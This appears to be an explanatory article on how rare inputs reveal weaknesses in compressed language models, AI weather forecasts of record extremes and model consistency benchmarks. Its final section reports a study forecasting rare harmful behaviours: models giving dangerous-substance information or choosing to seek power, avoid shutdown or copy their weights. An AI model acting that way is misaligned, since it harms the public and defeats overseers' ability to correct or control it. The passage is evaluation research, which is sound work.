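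Guessing could explain part of this. A model can sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name, and such guesses may survive compression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model guesses correctly on 10% of both popular and obscure questions, and recalls the answers to another 35% of the popular ones and 5% of the obscure ones. If pruning leaves the guesses intact but erases 40% of the recalled popular facts and 60% of the recalled obscure ones, accuracy falls from 45% to 31% on popular questions and from 15% to 12% on obscure ones. The model keeps 80% of its accuracy on obscure questions and only 69% on popular ones, even though it lost a larger share of its obscure facts. The accuracy figures cannot show whether this happened.

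*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) reports contrary evidence from compressing lookup tables that a language model consults for short sequences of tokens. Accuracy pooled over 40 tasks fell by only 0.07 points, but among questions the original model had answered correctly, the compressed model was more likely to make errors on those about less popular entities. The evidence is therefore mixed for obscure facts, but fairly strong for rare words in small models.

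### Distilled models

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. The student is a new model, so the fair comparison is with a model of the same size trained directly on the text.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, using students with 1 billion parameters. When training started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In a later phase, when the student had already learned a good deal, distillation still improved reasoning, but no version of it beat ordinary training on factual recall.

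This happened because the student still had to learn most of the facts about which the teacher was uncertain. It already knew 67% of the facts about which the teacher was most certain, but only 5% of those about which the teacher was least certain. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, ordinary training pushes the student's probability towards 1, but training on an equal mixture of the text and the teacher's predictions pushes it only towards 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. He et al. largely repaired the loss by using the teacher only for tokens it was confident about. They sorted facts by the teacher's uncertainty, which is an indirect measure of rarity.

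*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also finds that a student can do better on average while memorising less. One student predicted new text better than an ordinarily trained model of the same kind, although it memorised only 0.07% of its training examples, compared with 0.17% for the other model.

### Scarce capacity or narrow margins

Losses may be uneven because rare cases depend on weights that ordinary text seldom uses. Wanda, for example, chooses which weights to remove partly by running sample text through the model. If the sample is English, a weight that matters mainly for Swahili may look useless. The choice of sample can matter in quantization too. When Marie and Fujita quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits with a Bengali sample instead of an English one, the score for translation into Bengali rose from 44.9 to 48.0, while the score for French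 hardly changed.

Another possibility is that compression disturbs all answers equally, but answers to rare questions are easier to overturn. Suppose compression adds normal noise to the margin between the right answer and its closest rival. An answer with a margin of three standard deviations of the noise flips about 0.1% of the time, and one with a margin of half a standard deviation flips 31% of the time. If 1% of questions are rare and have the narrow margin, and the rest have the wide one, a model that got every answer right before compression would lose 31 percentage points on the rare questions and only 0.4 points overall.

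Wen and colleagues found evidence of narrow margins. After pruning, the model often ranked the first token of the right answer third or fourth instead of first. Across all languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model gave its single most likely answer, but the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Repeated attempts recovered far fewer of the failures in Bengali and Telugu, so pruning may have erased more of the model's ability in those languages.

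Difficult questions can have narrow margins even when they are of a common kind. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), quantization hardly affected performance on the two easiest levels of a maths test but reduced it much more on the three harder levels. *UniComp* (2026) reports that pruning a Llama model with Wanda cut its score on GSM8K, a very common test, from 76.8 to 19.5, while its knowledge scores fell much less.

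Singh and colleagues come closest to separating rarity from difficulty, because they kept the task the same and changed only the words. Of the rare words that Granite-4.0-H-1B could define before compression, it could no longer define 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third afterward. Six of the seven small models lost more of the rarer words in this way. Bad labels are an unlikely explanation, since the models had defined all these words correctly before compression.

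### A large compressed model or a small full one

When a model and its compressed copy have nearly the same average score, the copy is more likely than the original to do worse on rare inputs, especially if the model is small, the copy has fewer than 4 bits per weight, or the language it is used in has little text. It is harder to predict which of two models will do worse when they were different to begin with.

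A user with limited memory often has to choose between a heavily compressed large model and an uncompressed small one. In *M-Wanda* (2025), Llama models with half their weights removed did not outperform smaller unpruned ones on multilingual tests, even though the pruned models still had more weights.

Marie and Fujita's scores allow the same comparison for quantization. Qwen3-32B takes about 10 gigabytes at 2.6 bits per weight, and Qwen3-8B takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. When translating from English, the two models score within 0.3 points of each other on Japanese and French. The uncompressed 8B model leads by 1.4 points on Bengali and 1.8 on Malayalam, as might be expected without compression, but the compressed 32B model leads by 2.0 on Zulu. These gaps are small and come from single runs, so a user who needs Bengali, Malayalam or Zulu would have to test both models in that language.

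## Weather models on record-breaking days

In the earlier cases, a tester could recognise a rare input before any model answered. With record-breaking weather, the measurements a model receives may be ordinary, and nobody knows the case is rare until the record is broken.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record, and that a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. For example, a temperature that breaks the March record in Hamburg may be ordinary for March in Seville.

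Whether a test selects cases for rare inputs or rare outcomes affects how models rank. Selecting by outcome can reverse the order of two models even if both contain the same information.

### Physics models and AI models

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, starts from an estimate of the current weather, called an analysis, and solves the equations of motion step by step. Many meteorologists regard HRES, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as the best of these models. Its grid cells are about 9 kilometres wide.

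An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change. GraphCast, for example, predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours, and repeats this until it reaches the target day. AI models produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, but most still start from an estimate of current conditions made with a physics model. Many are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since 1979 or earlier that combines observations with an older ECMWF model.

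The equations of motion apply equally above and below a historical record, but a neural network was trained on few or no local examples beyond the record, so there is good reason to suspect it will do worse there.

### The first global test

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this suspicion over all land outside the Antarctic region. For each of 244,450 grid cells and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because a heatwave such as the one in Siberia that year breaks records in many neighbouring cells at once.

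The researchers compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three AI models predicted wind speed better at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

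The AI models predicted heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data. HRES had a much smaller bias. The AI models also predicted fewer records than occurred. The results were similar in 2018, across seasons and climate zones, and with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

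The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology publicized the finding in a press release, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026). The institute cautioned that underestimated extremes could lead to late or missing warnings, and quoted Zhang as saying that "one should not rely solely on AI" for high-risk applications.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on days when a record fell favours models that predict too many records. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with simulated outcomes that had a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster used all the available information correctly. Another, called the extremist, added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the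 good forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist.

The forecaster's dilemma is that a forecaster judged only after disasters does best by always predicting one. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, works out the best strategy for a rainfall forecaster whose employer checks only the hours with at least 20 millimetres of rain. Whenever that much rain is possible, however unlikely, the forecaster should predict the average amount expected if at least 20 millimetres falls. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a retail example. If a manager examines only the days when strawberries sold out early, the demand forecasts for those days will look too low even if they are right on average.

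The same selection can produce a bias that grows with the margin by which a day breaks the record. Suppose the best possible forecast for a day is 38 °C, with a normally distributed uncertainty of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The temperature exceeds the record on 16% of such days and averages 41.1 °C on those days, so the forecast looks 3.1 °C too low. It looks 3.9 °C too low on days above 41 °C and 4.7 °C too low on days above 42 °C. The increase is close to linear, although this forecaster has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that an ideal forecast of the average always shows a bias in this direction after such a selection, and that raising the cut-off cannot shrink it. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found therefore do not by themselves show that AI models cannot extrapolate.

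HRES did not show this growth to the same extent, possibly because it forecasts something different from the AI models. Training usually rewards a deterministic AI model (one that gives a single value) for a low squared error, and the value with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. As the future becomes less certain, this average moves towards normal weather. HRES instead computes one physically possible course of events, which can be as extreme as real weather.

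An invented example shows how rescaling forecasts can reverse a ranking. Forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from normal weather. Model P's forecasts vary as much as the weather does and have a correlation of 0.8 with it. Model Q multiplies each of P's forecasts by 0.8. Q has the lower mean squared error overall, 0.36 against 0.40, but on days when the outcome is 3 standard deviations above normal, P has the lower error, 0.72 against 1.40. Q also predicts values above 3 only about a fifteenth as often as they occur. The ranking reverses even though dividing Q's forecasts by 0.8 would turn them back into P's.

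Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran two checks. In one, they kept only the cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES again had lower errors. This check avoids selecting cases by their outcome, but it leaves out every record that either model failed to predict.

The other check is more informative. The researchers compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted. They could trade one for the other by shifting all of a model's forecasts up or down, which should compensate for much of the shrinkage in a model like Q. HRES had better precision than GraphCast at the same recall for all three kinds of record. This suggests that HRES's forecasts contained more information about records, but the result depends on which data the researchers treat as the truth.

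### Two formulas for the same forecasts

A later study that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared the scoring methods directly. It compared operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora with HRES on 708 start times in 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF analyses, and the researchers also checked the forecasts against those analyses. They kept the earlier study's definition of a record.

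For a forecast x, an outcome y and a record t, the outcome-weighted error is the ordinary squared error on the days when a record fell:

outcome-weighted error = (1/R) · Σ r(x − y)²

Here r is 1 if y is above t and 0 otherwise, and R is the number of records. The threshold-weighted error, which Taggart devised, uses all n cases:

threshold-weighted error = (1/n) · Σ [(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊]

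The sign ₊ means that a negative number in the brackets counts as zero. The formula is easier to read as four separate cases:

| | Record occurs | No record occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Record forecast | (x − y)² | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| No record forecast | (y − t)² | 0 |

Suppose the record is 40 °C, and a bold and a cautious model forecast three days:

| Day | Outcome | Bold forecast | Cautious forecast | Bold, threshold-weighted | Cautious, threshold-weighted |
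|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 °C | 41 °C | 39 °C | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 39 °C | 41 °C | 38 °C | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 38 °C | 41 °C | 38 °C | 5 | 0 |

Only day 1 counts towards the outcome-weighted error, which is 1 for the bold model and 9 for the cautious one. The threshold-weighted error is averaged over all three days and is 3 for the bold model and 1.33 for the cautious one. The bold model wins on the first measure but loses on the second because only the second counts its two false alarms.

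The threshold-weighted error treats missed records and false alarms differently. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C followed by 41 °C adds 1 point to the error, but a forecast of 41 °C followed by 39 °C adds 3. Taggart's interpretation of the score explains the difference. In this interpretation, many hypothetical users each take a precaution if the forecast exceeds a personal threshold, and those who decide wrongly lose money in proportion to the distance between their threshold and the actual temperature. The score counts only users whose thresholds are above the record. In both cases, those with thresholds between 40 and 41 °C decide wrongly, but their thresholds are on average 0.5 degrees from the actual temperature when it reaches 41 °C and 1.5 degrees from it when it reaches only 39 °C.

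By ordinary squared error, HRES was marginally best one day ahead for both temperature and wind. At longer lead times, Aurora predicted temperature best, and GraphCast had the lowest error for wind more than a week ahead. By the outcome-weighted error, HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind records at every lead time, and Pangu-Weather was generally worst. By the threshold-weighted error, calculated from the same forecasts of the same weather, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best.

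### How often each model raises the alarm

Counts of misses and false alarms show why the two scores disagree. The next table gives these counts for the heat records, pooled across all lead times. False alarms per 100 records are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that were false alarms | False alarms per 100 actual records | Share of threshold-weighted error from false alarms |
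|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 99 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 30 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 11 | 19% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 18 | 31% |

HRES predicted about 50% more heat records than occurred, while Aurora predicted 62% fewer. For cold and wind, HRES predicted about the right number, while the AI models predicted 52% to 90% fewer than occurred. HRES therefore missed fewer records of every kind. Missing fewer records lowers the outcome-weighted error, which doesn't count false alarms. False alarms account for 65% to 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error.

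Biegert and colleagues then split the threshold-weighted error into parts. One part measures discrimination, or how well higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Another measures miscalibration, the error that would disappear if each forecast were replaced with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts. The four models had similar discrimination, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. Most of the difference between HRES and the AI models was miscalibration, so the invented models P and Q represent the main effect fairly well.

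An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026), tried to remove calibration from the comparison. Its method converts each single forecast into a range of outcomes with probabilities. It finds the best conversion for each model under the condition that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower range of outcomes. Models P and Q would get the same score, because multiplying by 0.8 doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

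After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall at every lead time in 2020, measured against ERA5. The models' ranking also changed little as the threshold rose from ordinary weather to records. On the 2022 forecasts, measured against the ECMWF analysis, HRES did better on the same kind of score at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones.

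These scores describe potential rather than finished forecasts, because the researchers fitted the conversion to the same weather they used for the test. The conversion can only assign probability to values in the data used to fit it, so a forecaster who fitted it to past weather would give every new record a probability of zero, whichever model supplied the forecasts. Forecasters would need another method to turn an AI model's information into a usable warning for a record.

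### Which data count as the truth

Not every grid cell has a weather station, so researchers check global forecasts against reconstructions of the weather, which differ in how many records they show. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition of a record, 2020 had 53,345 wind records in ERA5 but 338,235 in the ECMWF analysis, which has a finer grid.

The main analysis measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against the ECMWF analysis, using records identified in ERA5. This is common practice because each model is then compared with the kind of data it starts from or trains on. But during these records, the heat and cold were slightly less extreme in the ECMWF analysis than in ERA5, so HRES had milder values to predict. The test of the operational models avoided this problem by using the ECMWF analysis throughout.

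Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with records from 1979 to 2019 that they identified in ERA5. They measured every model against both references. The table gives root mean square errors for forecasts two days ahead.

| Cases | Reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures (°C) | ERA5 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
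| All temperatures (°C) | ECMWF analysis | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Heat records (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat records (°C) | ECMWF analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| All wind speeds (m/s) | ERA5 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| All wind speeds (m/s) | ECMWF analysis | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Wind records (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind records (m/s) | ECMWF analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

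For temperature, whether HRES or the AI models lead depends on which reference the forecasts are scored against, on both ordinary and record days. When all the models are scored against the same reference, whichever it is, HRES keeps the same position relative to the AI models on both kinds of day. When HRES and GraphCast are each scored against their own reference, they are almost tied over all cases (0.96 and 0.98) but far apart on heat records (0.87 and 1.42), much as in the original study.

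The precision and recall results also depend on the reference dataset. In two-day forecasts of heat records, all three AI models had higher F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but lower scores when the ECMWF analysis was used instead.

The most persistent reversal in the data is for wind. Against ERA5, all three AI models beat HRES over all cases but lose to it on records, and HRES also leads on wind records when the ECMWF analysis is the reference. However, this reversal depends on selecting cases by their outcome. When HRES and an AI model both predicted a wind record, the AI model had the lower error against ERA5, and FuXi had the best F1 score for wind with that reference.

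### Forecasts that give probabilities

If physical and AI models both issue probabilities, there is no need to compare a single physical run with an average of possible outcomes. Weather services usually obtain probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 30% probability of a new record. Newer AI models also generate ensembles, but Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

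The evidence on heat so far goes against that expectation. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if a record is set and 0.09 if not, and lower scores are better. Because the score also includes days without a record, exaggerating the probability of records doesn't improve it overall.

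For three-day forecasts of record heat, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Both models scored better than the ensemble at every lead time from 12 hours to five days. A routine statistical correction improved the physics ensemble's score by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's advantage.

On 39% to 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, every member of the physics ensemble forecast a temperature below the one observed. This happened on 9% to 17% of heat records for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every physics forecast was too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

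These percentages also cover only records that occurred, so a model could score well by predicting too many. The corrected physics ensemble matched the AI models, at 9% to 16%, even though it predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number, so its low share of complete misses is more convincing.

The choice of reference affected this study as well. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 heat records and the ECMWF analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the operational AI models lost much of their lead, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also tested the models against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On station records, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics ensemble by 10% three days ahead and by 19% twelve hours later, while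 WeatherGen beat it by 7% and 16%. The stations are not wholly independent, because both reconstructions use their data, but none of the AI models had trained on them directly.

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind with four AI ensembles. They used a threshold-weighted probability score, which measures how well a forecast predicts both the chance of a record and its size. The table shows how much lower the AI ensembles' error was than the physics ensemble's, using ERA5 as the truth and records from 1979 to 2021.

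| Kind of record | AI ensembles compared | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | All four | 18% to 34% lower | 2% to 10% lower |
| Cold | All four | 34% to 41% lower | 9% to 17% lower |
| Wind | ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 | 16% to 19% lower | Lower |
| Wind | GenCast-mini | 29% higher | Higher |

GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, so its poor result for wind may not apply to the full version. But U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also fell behind the physics ensemble in ten-day forecasts of winds that broke the record by a wide margin.

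For heat, the AI models' advantage grew with the margin by which the record was broken, reaching between 55% and 62% in two-day forecasts at the most extreme level in the main comparison. Only 28 observations reached that level, and several may come from the same heatwave. The physics ensemble also predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often relative to ERA5. Some of that excess may be due to differences between the climates of ECMWF's current model and ERA5, which would make the AI models look better than they are.

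Much of the improvement for heat came from days without a record. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain two days ahead came from giving records a lower probability on days when none was set. On record days, its full range of predicted temperatures was 3% worse than that of the physics ensemble. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but the result does not show that WeatherNext 2 is better at predicting the record heatwaves that do occur. For the most extreme cold, by contrast, all four AI ensembles also had lower threshold-weighted errors on record days.

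Wessel and colleagues argue that many of the reported weaknesses of AI models come from comparing forecasts of different things. HRES was above the average of its own physics ensemble on more than 80% of the heat records, so it would have beaten that average under the earlier test. A random ensemble member would be above the average only about half the time, so the finer grid that HRES shares with the ECMWF analysis probably helped too. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still be limited in extrapolating beyond their training data, but find that the models' probabilities for record heat are currently no worse than the physics ensemble's.

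### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

The ranking still reverses on record-breaking days for someone who has only a single forecast from HRES or a deterministic AI model and takes it at face value. HRES misses fewer records and comes closer to their actual size, partly because it predicts records more often. The evidence that its forecasts also contain more information about records is weak for heat and cold and somewhat stronger for wind. With probabilistic forecasts, the AI models remain ahead on record heat, but the ranking on record wind depends on the model and the lead time.

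Which single forecast is better then depends on the cost of each mistake. For every 100 heat records, HRES misses 26 fewer than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. By the same calculation, the break-even ratio is about 2 for cold and for wind. A health service that can save lives by opening cool rooms probably has a much higher ratio. A builder who stops work for a day at every alarm may have a lower one. (The calculation treats all records as equally serious and pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead.)

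A user of Aurora could also reduce misses by issuing a warning whenever the forecast comes within about a degree of the record. If the models contain similar information, this should make Aurora's mistakes more like those of HRES. The precision and recall tests shifted GraphCast's forecasts in a similar way, but the results depended on the reference used, so a warning service would need to test such a rule on data from its own stations.

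The outcome-weighted error suits a decision only if false alarms do no harm. This is rare, because even a false alarm sent by free text message makes people less likely to heed the next one. The measure still usefully describes how far each model was from the record-breaking values that occurred. The threshold-weighted error suits users who act only on forecasts beyond the record and who lose as much for each degree of unnecessary precaution as for each degree of missing protection. An electricity supplier might be in this position if buying one unit of power too many costs as much as buying one too few.

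Neither formula suits a user for whom a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 units, it is worth taking whenever the probability of a record is above 5%. That user needs a model whose 5% forecasts come true about 5% of the time. They can check this by grouping past forecasts by the probability given, instead of by what happened afterwards.

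## Rare failures that small tests miss

In this section, a rare input is a request on which a model fails although it handles most similar requests, or one on which it fails only once in many attempts. These failures are harder to collect than record-breaking weather, which meteorologists can find in decades of data, because the request may look ordinary and the model may answer it correctly nine times before failing on the tenth. Two models with the same average score may differ in how often they fail this way, and a test of a thousand requests may be too small to show the difference.

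### Questions that are easy for people

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer within a minute or two. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but may differ in names, clause order or picture layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

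The single-try score is the share of all answers that were right. The consistency score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The consistency score for a family is the product of this number over its four questions. A single wrong answer in six lowers the number for that question from 1 to 5/15, so the family scores at most a third.

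The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on consistency. The next table shows ten of the 18 models.

| Model | Single try | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% |
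| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The 18 models rank in almost the same order on a single try as on consistency. Only two of the 153 pairs change places (Gemini 4 Carbon with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon with GPT-6.1 Terra), for a Kendall's tau of 0.97, and both changes are well within the margin of error. The gaps between models change much more. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency.

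Single-try accuracy and consistency could have ranked the models differently. Suppose one model always fails the same 5% of questions, all in the same few families, and another fails every question 5% of the time. Both score 95% on a single try, but on consistency the first scores 95% and the second scores 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. The real models' failure patterns differed less than these. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, but only 11 on the other three questions combined. Both scores are also calculated from the same six answers to each question, so a lucky run raises both.

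Kelly and colleagues also list 11 older models. With all 29 models included, 17 of the 406 pairs change order between the two measures, and tau is 0.91. If the models' errors are independent, none of these 17 pairs differs by more than the margin of error on both measures. In the largest shift, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 66.6% on a single try and Gemini 3 Flash scores 77.3%, but they are level on consistency, at 32.9% and 31.7%. Claude Sonnet 5's failures cluster more within families. If each model's failures had fallen on questions at random, consistency would have been about 11% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18% for Gemini 3 Flash.

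The models' ranking depends more on the subject of the questions than on whether consistency is required. When the 18 main models are ranked by consistency on vision questions instead of on maths and algorithmic questions, 17 of the 153 pairs change places (tau = 0.76), although some of this is noise because each category has only 40 or 51 families. Misread pictures caused about 73% of the wrong answers. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the picture questions and least accurate on maths.

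The amount of reasoning can also change which model leads. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Neon on consistency by 92.4% to 85.8%. At low effort, Neon leads by 86.8% to 74.3%. Someone who plans to use low effort should compare models at that setting.

### Choosing questions that models had failed

An original question entered the exam only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues used the same five models and two newer ones for the variants. Each family began with four variants, and the researchers later dropped one that their quality audit had flagged or, if it had flagged none, the one that models passed most often. Both the audit and this choice drew on answers from models in the final results, so those models' failures helped select the questions. As the researchers acknowledge, the scores are therefore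 a poor measure of how often models fail on everyday questions.

The effect on the ranking is less clear. Adding questions that every model always answers correctly would raise all the scores without changing the order on either measure. But the selection could distort the order if it left out questions that the seven models answered correctly but some newer models get wrong.

The selection of questions could also favour some developers. None of the seven models used to choose the originals and variants is among the 18 in the main results, but six of them came from Google or Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the selected questions would be harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took first, second and fourth place. The overall scores are not enough to measure any such effect. Five of the seven do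 appear in the list of 29, where they are at a more direct disadvantage and are involved in 7 of the 17 changes in order.

### Measuring a risk that has not yet appeared

Six answers per question cannot reveal a failure that happens once in a million. Yet *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events too rare to observe during development are likely to occur once a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast such events from a small test.

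The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response sampled from the model shows a specified behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request in all ten attempts but still comply once in 10,000 on average. The elicitation probability of compliance would then be 0.0001, which is more informative than ten refusals.

Much of the risk can come from very few queries. Suppose a model receives a million queries, one of which has a 30% chance of eliciting a harmful behaviour, while each of the others has a one-in-a-billion chance. On average, that one query would produce the behaviour 0.3 times, and all the others together about 0.001 times. A random test of 1,000 of these queries would miss the dangerous one 99.9% of the time. The risk can also be spread across many queries. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful response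 could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit one.

To estimate the largest values in a bigger set, they convert each elicitation probability p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, for high enough scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They estimate the constants a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a line. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this form.

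If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b. The paper gives the solution as

Q(n) = −(1/a)(log n − b)

but the sign of b is a slip. Solving the equation gives −(1/a)(log n + b), the form that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries is then e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

### How accurate the forecasts were

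Jones and colleagues tested two groups of behaviours. The first was giving information about 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that a model would produce a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging many responses.

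In the second group, the model chose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying its weights or other important information elsewhere. For these questions, the researchers used 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that give the model its role.

The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

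| Forecast | Error, line through top ten | Error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, dangerous substances | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Highest probability, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above a threshold, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

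Forecasts of the highest probability used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response extended to 500,000 queries. The largest extrapolations were about a thousandfold. For dangerous substances, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low.

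The average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is a factor of nearly 50. The average absolute errors were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. But a single pair of such forecasts could rank two models with confidence only if the models differed by much more than a factor of 50.

A smaller experiment sampled responses repeatedly and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in each one. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of only 0.17 on the same scale. This experiment covered a narrower range, with at most 10,000 queries, and included only substances for which a first sample had found no query above 50%.

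### Two tails that cross

The ranking of two models can depend on the number of queries. In an invented example, models X and Y have straight tails, with a = −3.32 and b = −17.93 for X, and a = −10.32 and b = −34.00 for Y. The table gives the forecast for each model's highest elicitation probability.

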